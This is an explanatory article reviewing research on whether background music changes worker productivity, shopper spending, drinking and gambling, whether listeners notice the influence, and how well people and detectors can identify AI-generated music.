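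All these studies also faced the Hawthorne problem, which is that people may change their behaviour because someone is studying them. The name comes from a Western Electric factory near Chicago, where researchers in the 1920s and 1930s reported that output rose after many changes to working conditions, including some that should have made no difference. Later analysts have disputed how much of this happened, but the problem is real, because workers notice when loudspeakers appear and managers start counting output more carefully.

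The cracker experiment partly answers this objection. Wyatt and Langdon kept measuring output during the five weeks without music, so if attention alone had raised output, it should have stayed high. But output may have fallen because the workers had taken the music as a kindness and resented losing it.

Being studied can also make people less cooperative. Beckett found one or two plants where music did little good because workers suspected they were "guinea pigs" in an experiment. Programmes did better where managers regularly asked workers what they wanted to hear. To separate the effect of the music from that of the attention, an experimenter would have to give some workers a different sound, or a different kind of improvement, with equal attention.

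Modern factory studies are rare, and they haven't settled the question. *Exploring the influence of music on cognitive performance* (Abbasi, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2024) studied 81 women who assembled medical infusion sets in Isfahan, Iran. The women worked with and without Mozart over two consecutive days. With the music, they made more products that passed quality control and did better on tests of memory and attention.

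Two days are too few to rule out other explanations. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers didn't use full random assignment. A better supply of parts on one day could have raised output, and people tend to do better when they retake the same memory test.

Polish researchers had already studied music's effect on assembly workers, although Abbasi and colleagues write that nobody had specifically done so before. *Effect of music on the general feeling of persons performing monotonous work* (1986) reports a survey of 80 women who assembled electronic equipment. Music greatly reduced the unpleasant feelings that monotony caused, but the researchers asked the women only how they felt.

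### Gains and losses that cancel out

A 2011 meta-analysis by Kämpfe, Sedlmeier and Renkewitz pooled experiments on how background music affects adult listeners. The average effect was about zero because benefits in some experiments cancelled out harm in others. Music tended to disturb reading and slightly impair memory, but it improved mood and performance in sport.

The average is therefore a poor guide for any particular workplace. A manager who plays the radio in a warehouse and in the legal department may get a small gain in one and a small loss in the other. Because results vary, suppliers can also easily find real studies that favour their products.

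Lyrics explain some of the harm. Souza and Barbosa (2023), in *Should We Turn off the Music?*, cite a later meta-analysis in which background music reduced reading performance by 0.19 standard deviations, and songs with words did more harm. In their own online experiment, Portuguese students did four tasks in silence, with instrumental hip-hop, the kind streaming channels offer for studying, and with Portuguese pop songs. Between 113 and 123 students did each task.

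The songs reduced scores for remembering words, remembering the colours of pictures and understanding sentences, each by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their effect on mental arithmetic was smaller (0.19) and could have been due to chance. The instrumental music had no clear effect, though the experiment could have missed a very small one.

The students noticed that the songs distracted them, but they sometimes thought the instrumental music was helping when it did not improve their scores. Muzak's arrangers were probably right to remove the singing, at least for people who work with words, but that alone would only let listeners work about as well as they would in silence.

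### Music sold for concentration

Apps and streaming services now sell work music directly to workers. Three recent sets of experiments tested such products, and in each, the company that supplied the music, or people who had worked with that company, helped produce the research.

Brain.fm, an American company, makes the loudness of its tracks pulse about 16 times a second, which is meant to strengthen brain rhythms linked to attention. Woods, Sampaio and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid modulation in music supports attention in listeners with attentional difficulties*, had 83 people watch digits on a screen and press a key for every one except zero. Each person did this with a Brain.fm track, with a slow track by another artist and with pink noise, a steady hiss.

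People who heard the Brain.fm track first did better than people who started with one of the other sounds, but no benefit appeared when the track came later. The researchers then repeated the task with 34 people in a brain scanner and 40 wearing electrodes. Brain activity differed between the sounds, but participants were about equally accurate with all three.

The two original tracks differed in much more than flutter, so Woods and colleagues also added different flutters to otherwise identical music. Among 82 people, those with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) held their performance better over time with 16 pulses a second. This result only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.048). Chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about one time in twenty. In another 93 people, making the flutter stronger or weaker had no detectable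 effect. None of the experiments included silence, so they can't show that the music is better than no music.

The paper originally declared no competing interests. In April 2026, *Author Correction* (Woods, Sampaio and colleagues, 2026) replaced that statement with one disclosing that Woods works for Brain.fm and holds equity options in it, and that another author was an employee with equity during the research.

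A second experiment gives the best evidence for any of these products. In *Effects of music advertised to support focus on mood and processing speed*, Orpella, Bowling and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 196 people to one of four sounds: rhythmic, fairly fast "work flow" music from a music therapy app; slow, sparse "deep focus" music from a streaming service; current pop hits; or recorded office noise. For six minutes, participants pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows around it.

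| Sound | People whose mood improved | Change in response time over the task |
|---|---|---|
| Work flow music | 76% | About 30 milliseconds faster |
| Deep focus music | 44% | About 44 milliseconds slower |
| Pop hits | 37% | About 24 milliseconds slower |
| Office noise | 36% | About 25 milliseconds slower |

The response times in the table come from multiplying the average change per trial by the length of the task. People usually take 400 to 500 milliseconds to respond in such tests, so the changes are noticeable but modest. Accuracy didn't differ between the groups, partly because almost everyone got nearly everything right.

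Two products marketed with much the same promise therefore had quite different results. Orpella and colleagues suggest that music speeds people up when it is both pleasant and arousing. Listeners liked the deep focus music just as much as the work flow music, but it was much less energetic. Track length is another possible reason. Each work flow track ran for ten minutes without a break, while people who heard deep focus music or pop hits had to adjust to a new track about every three minutes.

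The therapy app supplied the work flow tracks, and two of the study's authors had helped write the app's guidelines for composing them and had reviewed each track. These ties don't make the result wrong, and the random assignment is a strength. But employers can't judge from a six-minute test with arrows how the music affects a day's work.

Energetic music did less well in the third case. Gigliotti, Lauret and Delevoye-Turrell (2025), in *The sonic energy of background music impacts cognitive performances*, tested 34 people in silence, with a calm piece at 60 beats a minute and with a lively one at 120. Filboost, a French company with which at least one author is affiliated, composed both pieces.

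On a similar arrow task, conflicting arrows delayed people by 89 milliseconds with the lively music, compared with 83 in silence and 80 with the calm piece. Gigliotti and colleagues interpret the larger delay as poorer mental control. But the gap between easy and difficult trials widened because people were about 6 milliseconds faster on the easy ones than in silence, and they were no slower on the difficult ones. Neither piece improved accuracy. When people had two minutes to think of words beginning with a given letter, they came up with about 21 in all three conditions.

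None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens when someone plays the same music every day. *The Impact of Background Music on Flow, Work Engagement and Task Performance* (Sun, 2025) directly tested how music affects task performance, but didn't use a commercial focus product. It randomly assigned 428 Chinese students to silence, electronic dance music, calm ambient music or a Mozart sonata while they repeated strings of digits backwards. Mozart increased flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task, and dance music reduced it. The link to better recall was indirect, estimated with a statistical model in which flow affected engagement and engagement affected performance.

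The students then listened to their assigned sound for 20 minutes a day. After 30 days, the effect of Mozart's music on flow had fallen by 53%. Sun recommends that employers change the music every week. Muzak's programmers had also worried that the effect of music would wear off, and they relied on 15 minutes of silence.

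## Did music make shoppers spend more?

Music probably makes shoppers spend a little more in some shops at some times. A famous study published in 1982 reported a 38% rise in supermarket sales with slow music, but researchers who later tested tempo in far more stores found no effect on total sales. There is better evidence that music can increase sales compared with silence under certain conditions, and that it can influence which of two similar products people choose.

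### Slow music in one supermarket

Ronald Milliman, an American marketing researcher, played instrumental music at different tempos in one supermarket for nine weeks. Retail Design Lab's *Speed of movement of the consumer* gives his tempos as 72 beats a minute for slow music and 92 or more for fast. Shoppers walked more slowly to the slow music, and sales were 38.2% higher than with the fast music. The explanation was that people who walk slowly see more products and so buy more. The result is in line with Tonada's claim that tempo can change sales by more than 30%.

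A 38% rise means a customer who would have spent €50 spends €69. That is hard to believe for groceries, because a household can only eat so much. Some of the extra spending would have to be on food that people would otherwise have bought later or somewhere else. The study also had only one store, so it had to compare some days with others, and sales vary from day to day for reasons such as paydays and the weather. Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues (2011), in *It is all in the mix*, point out that Milliman didn't report adjusting for such influences.

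*Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington and Capella, 1996) also studied one supermarket, with 140 adult shoppers. The tempo and volume of the music had no observable effect. Shoppers who liked the music more stayed longer and spent more, but researchers can't randomly assign people to like a song. Someone in a good mood with time to spare may both enjoy the music more and shop for longer.

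Their experiment was too small to contradict Milliman. Suppose 70 people heard each tempo and spending varied as much as in the earlier example, with an average of €30 and a standard deviation of €30. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would then be about €10, a third of the average bill, so even a 38% rise would barely have exceeded it.

### Twelve days in Switzerland

Knoferle and colleagues tested whether music affected sales in three Swiss department stores in 2010. They chose pop and rock songs that were either slow (about 85 beats a minute on average) or fast (about 160), and in either a major or a minor key. Each of the four combinations played on one Thursday, one Friday and one Saturday over four weeks. Slow music led to 12% more sales than fast music when the songs were in a minor key, but tempo made no difference when they were in a major key.

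They suggest that Western listeners prefer the familiar pairing of slow tempos with minor keys, or that sad music makes people spend to cheer themselves up. Either could be true, but the evidence for a difference between major and minor keys is weak. All three stores played the same music at the same time, so each combination of tempo and key ran on only three days. The schedule also didn't spread the combinations evenly across the four weeks, and sales fell from week to week.

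Knoferle and colleagues adjusted for the week, the day and the weather. Before the adjustment, slow music had an advantage of about 8% in minor and 4% in major, and the difference between those advantages only just passed the usual statistical threshold. After it, the advantage rose to about 12% in minor and vanished in major. Twelve days is very little data for separating the effect of the music from the effects of the week, the day and the weather.

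### All the Dutch stores of a beauty chain

The next test, reported in *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025), was much larger and used all 140 Dutch stores of a cosmetics and perfume chain. For six weeks in the spring of 2024, 70 stores played slow music and 70 played fast music. A professional company made the playlists and tried to keep everything but the tempo the same. The researchers sorted the stores by type and repeated the random assignment until the two groups had almost the same turnover in the previous year.

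Stores with slow music sold 7.3 fewer units a week than stores with fast music, with a standard error of 17.1. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from 41 fewer units a week to 26 more. The data are therefore compatible with slow music reducing sales, increasing them or making no difference.

The units are euros divided by a number that the retailer did not disclose. Dividing them by the sales that the statistical model predicts for each type of store gives percentages. If sales were similar the year before, a high-traffic store had weekly sales of about 520 units and the other types had 210 to 230. The top of the interval, 26 units, is then 5% of sales for a high-traffic store and about 12% for a smaller one, and the average store falls in between.

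Slow music could not have raised this chain's sales by anywhere near 38%. A 12% rise is also very unlikely, unless nearly all the stores were of the smaller types. But slow music could still have raised sales by 3% or 4%, which would be worth the price of a new playlist to a retailer.

Once the model allowed for the type of store, a store's turnover in the same weeks of the previous year hardly predicted its turnover during the experiment. A shop that does well one spring usually does well the next, so this suggests that the sales data were noisy. Cleaner data might have given a narrower interval.

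### Did slow music work on loyal customers?

In the one positive result Krywuczky and colleagues report, slow music increased sales to members of the chain's loyalty programme. Their measure, Member Sales Participation, rose by 3.6 points (p = 0.013), or roughly 3% to 4%.

They define it as the sales attributed to members, which sounds like a sum of money, but the numbers look more like a share. The smaller types of store scored 12 to 21 points higher than the high-traffic stores, although they sold less than half as much. A sum should be larger in busy stores, but a share could well be smaller, because a busy store probably gets more passers-by without a loyalty card.

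Members' share of sales can rise even if members spend no more than before. If members account for €60 of every €100 a store takes, and other customers cut their spending from €40 to €35, the members' share rises from 60% to 63%. Total turnover didn't rise in the slow stores, so the experiment can't show whether members bought more or other customers bought less.

The result could also be due to chance. Krywuczky and colleagues also analysed turnover per customer and the number of new memberships, but left those results out for lack of space. With four separate outcomes, the probability that at least one reaches p = 0.013 by chance is about 5%.

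A second Dutch experiment, again at a beauty retailer, measured members' spending separately. *D6.6 Living Labs Second Round* (de Miguel Molina, de Miguel Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 stores played slow, medium or fast music for two weeks. Removing outliers left 134 stores. Tempo had no detectable effect on total turnover or on turnover from members or non-members. Members' turnover averaged 414 units with slow music and 412 with fast.

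The second experiment did not repeat the loyalty result, but this is weak evidence against it. Although the report presents the second experiment as the more powerful, its 95% interval for total turnover with slow music runs from about 16% lower to 19% higher. It could easily have missed a 3% or 4% rise among members.

| Study | Where | Sales with slow music, compared with fast |
|---|---|---|
| Milliman, 1982 | One supermarket, nine weeks | 38% higher |
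| Herrington and Capella | One supermarket, 140 shoppers | No detectable difference |
| Knoferle and colleagues | Three department stores, 12 days | 12% higher in minor, no difference in major |
| Krywuczky and colleagues | 140 beauty stores, six weeks | No detectable difference |
| De Miguel Molina and colleagues | 134 beauty stores, two weeks | No detectable difference |

The second Dutch experiment may not be a fair test of Milliman's result. Its slow playlist averaged 100 beats a minute, which Milliman would have counted as fast, and its fast playlist averaged only 122. People also shop differently for perfume and for groceries. But Knoferle and colleagues used tempos that were much further apart than Milliman's and still found less than a third of his effect. Most likely, his 38% was mostly due to chance or something else that differed between the days.

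Slow music may have improved the staff's mood. In the second experiment, staff who answered a questionnaire rated their mood at work about 8 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 101, in stores with slow music than in the others. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the groups didn't differ on several other questions.

### Crowds and weekdays

Other field experiments have compared music with silence, and some of these found higher sales, but only in certain conditions.

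Klemens Knoferle, who led the Swiss study, later worked with a chain of convenience stores in northern Europe. *Lively tunes boost sales in crowded stores* (2017) describes the experiment, which ran for six weeks in 460 small stores and produced 43,676 observations. In crowded stores, fast music raised the value of the average basket by roughly 8% compared with no music, because shoppers bought more items rather than more expensive ones. Music had little effect when there were few shoppers.

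This is close to the opposite of Milliman's advice. Slowing people down may be useful in a large supermarket with empty aisles but pointless in a small shop where they are already stuck behind one another. However, the researchers couldn't assign crowds at random. Crowded hours may also be when commuters come in for lunch or a snack, and perhaps commuters respond to lively music whether or not the shop is crowded.

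Researchers tracked about 150,000 shopping trips at a supermarket chain in Stockholm. Music raised spending by more than 10% from Monday to Thursday but not at the weekend, according to the University of Bath's *In-store music makes supermarket shoppers spend more* (2023). Instrumental background music and current hits with vocals worked equally well. Store managers had expected the weekend to be the better time for music, one of the researchers told Supermarket News.

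If a store makes half its sales from Monday to Thursday, a 10% rise on those days increases weekly sales by about 5%. The weekly gain would be smaller if music slightly reduces weekend sales, which the researchers think is possible.

In *Understanding How Music Influences Shopping on Weekdays and Weekends* (2022), Ahlbom, Roggeveen and colleagues argue that people are mentally tired on weekdays, and that music lifts their mood and makes them less careful about what they buy. In a follow-up, half of the shoppers heard music. On weekdays, they rated their feelings at 4.31 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.96 for those who heard none, according to Kanebridge News' *Shopping During the Week?*. There was no significant difference at the weekend.

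The pattern appeared in two field studies and a pooled analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation, even though dividing a week into parts gives researchers more chances to find an effect. It is harder to establish that tiredness is the cause, because weekday shoppers also differ in what they come for and how many people they bring. The University of Bath says the effect holds even for retired people, who haven't spent the day at work, and its explanation is that everyone has absorbed the rhythm of the working week.

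### French music and French wine

Music in shops has its largest effects on which product people choose, not how much they spend. Researchers at the University of Leicester displayed four French wines and four very similar German ones in an English supermarket, with flags to mark the countries. For two weeks, they played French music on some days and German music on others. The Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the sales figures.

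| Music | French bottles sold | German bottles sold | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

If shoppers' inclination to buy French wine follows a bell curve, raising the wine's share of sales from 35% to 83% takes a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations, several times the size of most effects in this field. Chance would almost never produce such a gap if each bottle were a separate decision. But one customer may have bought several of the 82 bottles, and a single large purchase on a day with French music could have noticeably changed the total.

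The conditions were also unusually favourable to an effect. The wines cost and tasted much the same, the display played the music, and flags showed which bottles matched it. A shopper who came in for a particular Riesling had little reason to switch. In *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999) explain the result by association, with French music bringing France, and so French wine, to mind. Most buyers seemed unaware of the music's influence.

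The experiment also cannot show that music sells more wine, because it included no days without music for comparison. Shoppers bought 48 bottles from the display when French music played and 34 when German music played. A supermarket that earns the same on both wines would gain nothing when shoppers switch from German to French wine, but an importer of French wine would gain a lot.

Classical music seems to have led customers at an American wine shop to choose more expensive bottles. Areni and Kim (1993), in *The influence of background music on shopping behavior*, alternated it with Top 40 hits over two months. Customers spent more when classical music played, though they did not buy more wine. Areni and Kim think the music worked because it suited the setting. They studied only one shop, and classical music might not have the same effect in a discount warehouse.

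Volume can also affect what people buy. In two field experiments and several laboratory studies on food sales, Biswas, Lund and Szocs (2019) found that quiet music or background noise led people to buy more healthy food than loud music or no music did, apparently because it relaxed them. This kind of steering might benefit shoppers as well as shops.

### Music that fits the brand

Suppliers often promise that music matched to a brand will sell more than other music. The two wine studies give this some support, since their music had an obvious connection with the products on sale. The evidence for matching music to a brand's overall style is weaker.

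De Miguel Molina and colleagues describe a Finnish test in which hardware store customers heard either familiar, commercially licensed songs or unfamiliar, copyright-free music. Customers found the familiar songs more enjoyable and a better fit with the store, but their mood and purchases were largely the same with either kind of music. Staff, who heard the music all day, reported better moods and more energy with the familiar songs.

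This test is relevant to generated music, which is unfamiliar and usually royalty-free. If the result holds elsewhere, a shop that switches to generated music may lose little in sales, but its staff may enjoy their days less.

*Effects of employees’ opportunities to influence in-store music on sales* tested what happened when Filippa K, a fashion chain, gave employees more say over the music in eight of its Stockholm stores. The employees tended to choose faster tracks. Krywuczky and colleagues let half of their 140 stores pick one of three playlists, all at the tempo they had assigned to that store. Having this choice made no difference to sales turnover.

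### What the pooled results measure

In the meta-analysis *Setting the tone with the tune*, Garlin and Owen (2006) pooled 148 effects from 32 studies of background music and found small to moderate effects on feelings, time spent and what they call value returns. A second meta-analysis, *Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2016), covered 66 studies with 15,621 people, but those totals include experiments on scent and colour, so the music results come from far fewer people.

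Roschk and colleagues report correlations, which the table converts to standard deviations (d). A positive number means a higher score with music than without.

| Outcome | People | Effect of music (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 2,441 | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.21 |
| Pleasure | 2,489 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Satisfaction with the shop | 877 | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Intention to buy or return, and some actual spending | 3,116 | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.37 |

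The analysis compares any music with none, so the calming effect of slow music and the exciting effect of fast music would partly cancel out. This could explain why it found no clear effect on arousal, even though loud, fast music reliably raises it.

Most of these outcomes are ratings. A researcher can hand out a questionnaire in an afternoon, whereas sales figures require a retailer's cooperation and vary so much that a real effect is easy to miss. Pleasant music would also naturally improve satisfaction with a shop, because the music is part of the shop, and customers can give a higher rating without spending more.

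Intentions are a poor guide to spending. In the €30 example, an effect of 0.26 on actual spending would mean nearly €8 more per customer, or 26%. None of the large field experiments found an increase close to that large. Roschk and colleagues put actual spending in the same category as intentions to buy, visit or return, so their average can't show the effect on spending alone.

The effects also varied a lot around the average. Music had a larger effect on intentions in services such as restaurants (d of about 0.4) than in shops (about 0.2). Roschk and colleagues suggest that customers rely more on their surroundings when there is no product to inspect. Effects were no smaller in real premises than in imagined ones, which counts against the idea that music only works on volunteers in laboratories.

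All these figures could still be too high if studies that found no effect went unpublished. Roschk and colleagues calculate that it would take 314 such studies to wipe out the result for intentions, so the true effect is probably not zero. But far fewer could have made a small effect look twice its size.

### How the results reach shopkeepers

Shopkeepers mostly hear about this research from people who sell or license music, and the findings tend to sound stronger by the time they reach shops. An article in The Conversation says that the right music typically raises sales by 10% to 20%. AKM (2026), which licenses music in Austria, writes that after 40 years of research "there is no longer any doubt" that music can influence customers in shops.

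The Dutch experiments were part of Music360, an EU-funded project whose partners include several music licensing bodies. VU Amsterdam's *The right music increases sales and improves customer experience* (2026) presents the 140-store result under the words "Slower pace leads to higher sales in stores" and doesn't mention that total turnover stayed the same. *Music Proves Its Value* (2026), from the Dutch licensing body BumaStemra, says tempo had a limited positive effect on loyalty card holders in the 149-store experiment, but the project's own report says it had none.

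A Finnish figure has changed even more. On one page, Music360's *Living Labs Report 2024-2025* says that 41% of customers spent more than they had planned. On another, it says that music increased unplanned purchases by 41%. Only the second claim is about an effect of music, because many people also buy more than they planned in shops that play none.

Licensing bodies earn money when shops play licensed songs, so they have a reason to tell shopkeepers that music pays and that free music doesn't. BumaStemra also concludes that free music doesn't pay, and warns businesses that AI-generated music lacks the same emotional impact. The project's full report sets out the failed results in detail, but the brochure leaves them out.

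### Drinking and gambling

Buying an extra yoghurt does a shopper little harm, but alcohol and gambling can do a great deal. The evidence on how music affects drinking and gambling is older and comes mostly from small studies.

In a second well-known experiment, published in 1986, Milliman observed 1,382 customers of one restaurant on Fridays and Saturdays over eight weeks. With slow music they stayed longer and drank more alcohol, plausibly because people who linger tend to order another round. *The impact of pitch, volume and tempo on the atmospheric effects of music* (Sullivan, 2002) found a significant effect of volume but not of tempo in another restaurant, though it covered only ten groups of diners.

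Loud music seems to make people drink faster. In a French field experiment published in 2008, Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues watched 40 young men drinking beer in bars. When the music was louder, the men ordered more drinks and finished each one sooner. This may be because they couldn't hear each other and so talked less, or because the noise excited them. The study was too small to show which explanation is right or to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

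A bar can also use music to influence who comes in. Managers at The George in Dublin told Music360's researchers that they play commercial music instead of dance and techno because it attracts a drinking crowd rather than a drug crowd. Alcohol sales could therefore rise without the music making any individual drink more.

Slot machines use sound differently, because each sound follows a bet. On a machine with many betting lines, a player can stake a dollar, get 20 cents back and hear the same kind of jingle that follows a real win. In 2014 Mike Dixon and colleagues in Canada had 96 gamblers play a simulated machine with and without winning sounds. The sounds increased players' arousal, and most players preferred having them on. Players overestimated how often they had won, and the sounds made the overestimate larger. That gives players a reason to keep playing, but an experiment on a simulator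 can't show how much more of their own money they would lose.

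## Do listeners notice that they are being steered?

Listeners usually notice that music is playing, but they are poor judges of whether it affects them. They also can't tell by listening why somebody chose it, and most can't reliably tell whether a machine made it. Noticing one of these things doesn't mean noticing the others, so someone who recognises an AI-generated song in a bar may not know that the manager turned it up to sell more beer.

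### What the wine buyers said

In the English supermarket where French music raised sales of French wine and German music raised sales of German wine, few buyers thought the music had influenced them. Researchers approached buyers just after they had chosen a bottle, and 44 of them, about half, answered questions. The Decision Lab's *How in-store music increased French wine sales by 330%* reports that the researchers asked why they had picked that wine, which country's wine they usually preferred, and how far the music made them think of France or Germany, before asking whether it had influenced their choice.

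One person named the music unprompted. According to *Chardonnay Chauvinism* (Browne, 1997), a report on the first published paper, six of the 44 said yes to the last question, "Did the type of music playing influence your choice of wine?" Most also agreed that the music had made them think of the country it came from. So most had heard and recognised the music but didn't connect it with their choice of wine.

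An earlier newspaper story, Rowe's *Wine is music to the palate* (1997), says that one person out of 86 linked their choice of wine to the music. The display sold 82 bottles in all, so 86 may be a rough count of purchases rather than of people interviewed.

The count of six may be too high, because the interviewer had already brought up the music, which made "yes" an easier answer. It may also be too low, because it is a little embarrassing to admit that accordion music influenced your choice of wine.

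Many of the people who said no were probably right. French wine's share of sales was about 50 percentage points higher with French music than with German music. If the 44 were typical buyers, and music never pushed anyone towards the other country's wine, about 22 of them chose a bottle they wouldn't have chosen with the other music playing. So roughly 16 to 22 of the 38 people who said no were wrong, and the rest were right.

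When the effect is weak, nearly everyone who says the music didn't change what they did is right. Suppose music raises the share of shoppers who make an unplanned purchase from 10% to 14%. Out of 100 shoppers, 96 would have done the same without it. Even among the 14 who bought something unplanned, 10 would have done so anyway. If all 100 told a researcher that the music hadn't affected them, the researcher still wouldn't know whether it had worked.

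### Influences people miss and influences they imagine

The wine result fits a much older finding that people often give wrong reasons for what they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

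People also report influences that didn't happen. In another of the experiments, 90 students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither disruption changed how they rated the film, but viewers thought at least one had. The Portuguese students who believed instrumental hip-hop was helping them made a similar mistake.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what had influenced them. They also acknowledged that they had chosen badly, since most of the influences they expected to work had no effect, and many that they expected to do nothing worked. Although they were trained psychologists, they were no better at predicting what would sway people than the people were at explaining it afterwards.

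One experiment shows how hard it is to score people's answers about whether they were influenced. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the share who gave the expected word, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When asked, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. But the pairs had changed the answers of only about one in ten, so "no" was correct for most students, and some of those who said "yes" were wrong.

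Smith and Miller (1978) argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their general claim in a way that no evidence could disprove, and that some of the experiments used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed one, they found clear evidence that people did have some access to their own thinking. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position itself may not have caused the stocking choices. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that shoppers tend to hold off choosing until they have seen everything. Someone who looks from left to right and settles on the last pair could then truthfully say that she didn't care where it lay.

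Newer experiments suggest that people know their own reasons fairly well when they are deliberately weighing options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose 100 times between two homes, or two films, that differed in nine ways, such as size and traffic noise. Afterwards, people reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the same weights from their choices. The reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen every choice they made.

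This doesn't help the wine buyer much, because Morris and colleagues put every feature on the screen and asked about each of them. The accordion music in the background isn't a feature of the wine, and nobody weighs it up. A shopper may accurately report that she cares more about price than country and still not know why she thought of France.

### Sounds too quiet to hear

Shop music that people ignore is still loud enough to hear, unlike subliminal messages, which people can't consciously make out even when they try. There is no good evidence that subliminal messages change what people do.

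The music in the wine aisle was well above both of the thresholds that Vokey's *Subliminal Messages* describes. Below the subjective threshold, people say they are only guessing whether a sound was there, but their guesses are better than chance. Below the objective threshold, their guesses are no better than chance, and there is no convincing evidence that the sound's meaning affects anyone.

Companies once made good money selling tapes that hid messages such as "I have high self-worth" under soft music. In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave such tapes to 237 people who wanted a better memory or more self-esteem. They swapped the labels on some of the memory and self-esteem tapes, and neither the users nor the people who tested them knew which tapes were mislabelled.

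After a month, neither kind of tape had the effect its maker claimed. Everyone's memory and self-esteem scores had risen somewhat, whichever tape they used, as might happen with a placebo. More than a third of the users believed they had improved in whatever was named on the label. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that any such product works, including music for concentration. Vokey adds that none of nine studies of subliminal tapes supported the makers' claims, and that one researcher who analysed a collection of tapes found only music on them.

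By 1979 about 50 department stores were also mixing messages such as "I am honest; I will not steal" into their background music at very low volume. They reported less theft, but Vokey notes that nobody produced evidence for it. The man behind the best-known test of subliminal advertising, in a New Jersey cinema, admitted in 1962 that he had made it up. Britain and Australia had already banned the technique by then.

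Psychologists can produce small subliminal effects in the laboratory, but only under narrow conditions. The University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) explains that the hidden stimulus must come within about a tenth of a second of what it is meant to influence, and the person must respond quickly. A shopper who hears a message at the entrance may take several minutes to reach the shelf, which is far longer than that.

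Reversed speech is an in-between case, because listeners can hear the sound but not what it means. In the 1980s American preachers claimed that rock records contained satanic messages that listeners absorbed without knowing it. Vokey and Don Read tested messages they had recorded backwards and found no sign that the meaning affected what listeners did. People do hear words in reversed speech once someone tells them what to listen for, such as "we smell sausage" when "Jesus loves you" is played backwards.

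### Telling machine music from human music

According to the most quoted figure, 97% of people can't recognise AI-generated music. It comes from an online survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Wendel reports that everyone heard three tracks, two of them fully AI-generated, and had to say which were which. All three were rock, and the real one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

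People had to get all three tracks right to pass, as The Verge Today explains. Someone who judged each track correctly 70% of the time, much better than guessing, would still fail about two times in three.

The 3% pass rate is also too low for random guessing, which would get all three tracks right one time in eight, or 12.5%. If people called each track human four times out of five, whatever they heard, about 3% would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032). Many may instead have taken the 1970 recording for a fake, and answers of "don't know", if the survey allowed them, would also lower the figure. The survey shows that people are often wrong, but not that AI-generated music sounds the same as human music.

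In another, fairer experiment, researchers paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human-made songs and asked people to pick the AI song in each pair. Guessing would give 50%. According to Scientific American, people were right 53% of the time when the songs were paired at random and 66% of the time when they were similar in style. Similar pairs are probably easier because any remaining differences are more likely to come from the AI than from the genre. Suno had released a better model by the time the results appeared, so people may already do worse than 66%. Shoppers also don't have a similar human-made song for comparison.

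People rely a lot on expectation when they judge whether AI made a piece of music. The UCSD Guardian's *Can you tell AI music from human music* (2026) describes an experiment in Missouri in which people guessed whether humans or AI had composed short pieces of electronic and classical music. Humans had composed all of them. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reports that people more often attributed the electronic pieces to AI.

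Stammer and colleagues played 178 people only AI-generated music. They told one group that AI had composed it, told another that it came from film soundtracks, and asked a third to guess the composer of each piece. Of the things the researchers measured, people's general attitude to AI best predicted how much they liked the music and how strongly they felt it.

The best clues that music is AI-generated often come from outside the music. Sayers (2026), in *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*, advises listeners to check whether the artist existed online before the first release, became popular suspiciously fast, or credits real people. Those checks may work on a streaming service, but shoppers hearing music over a supermarket loudspeaker get none of this information.

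### What detectors can find

Software can detect generated music much better than people can, at least when it has been trained on music from the same generator. Generated audio contains small regularities, for example in its frequencies, that people don't notice. Detectors learn to spot these from examples, so they may miss music from a new generator that leaves different traces.

In *IncrementDET*, Du, Li and He (2026) tested how well detectors identify AI-generated music from new generators, using 12 generators introduced one at a time. They set each detector to wrongly flag about 5% of human-made tracks. An established detector caught at most 27.4% of the tracks from a generator that was new to it. Their own detector caught 57.2%, and 93.2% once they gave it 25 examples.

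The detector has a small test for each known generator and flags a track if any test gives a strong enough result. Each added test raises the chance of a false alarm, so all the tests must become stricter as more generators are covered. With 12 generators, each test must wrongly flag no more than about 0.43% of human-made tracks.

When most of the music is human-made, even a 5% false alarm rate can make many of the detector's flags wrong. If a shop's library had 1,000 tracks, 100 of them made by a brand-new generator, the detector would catch about 57 of the 100 but also flag about 45 of the 900 human tracks. Nearly half of the flagged tracks would therefore be human-made. With 25 examples to learn from, the detector would catch 93 of the generated tracks, but it would still flag the same number of human ones.

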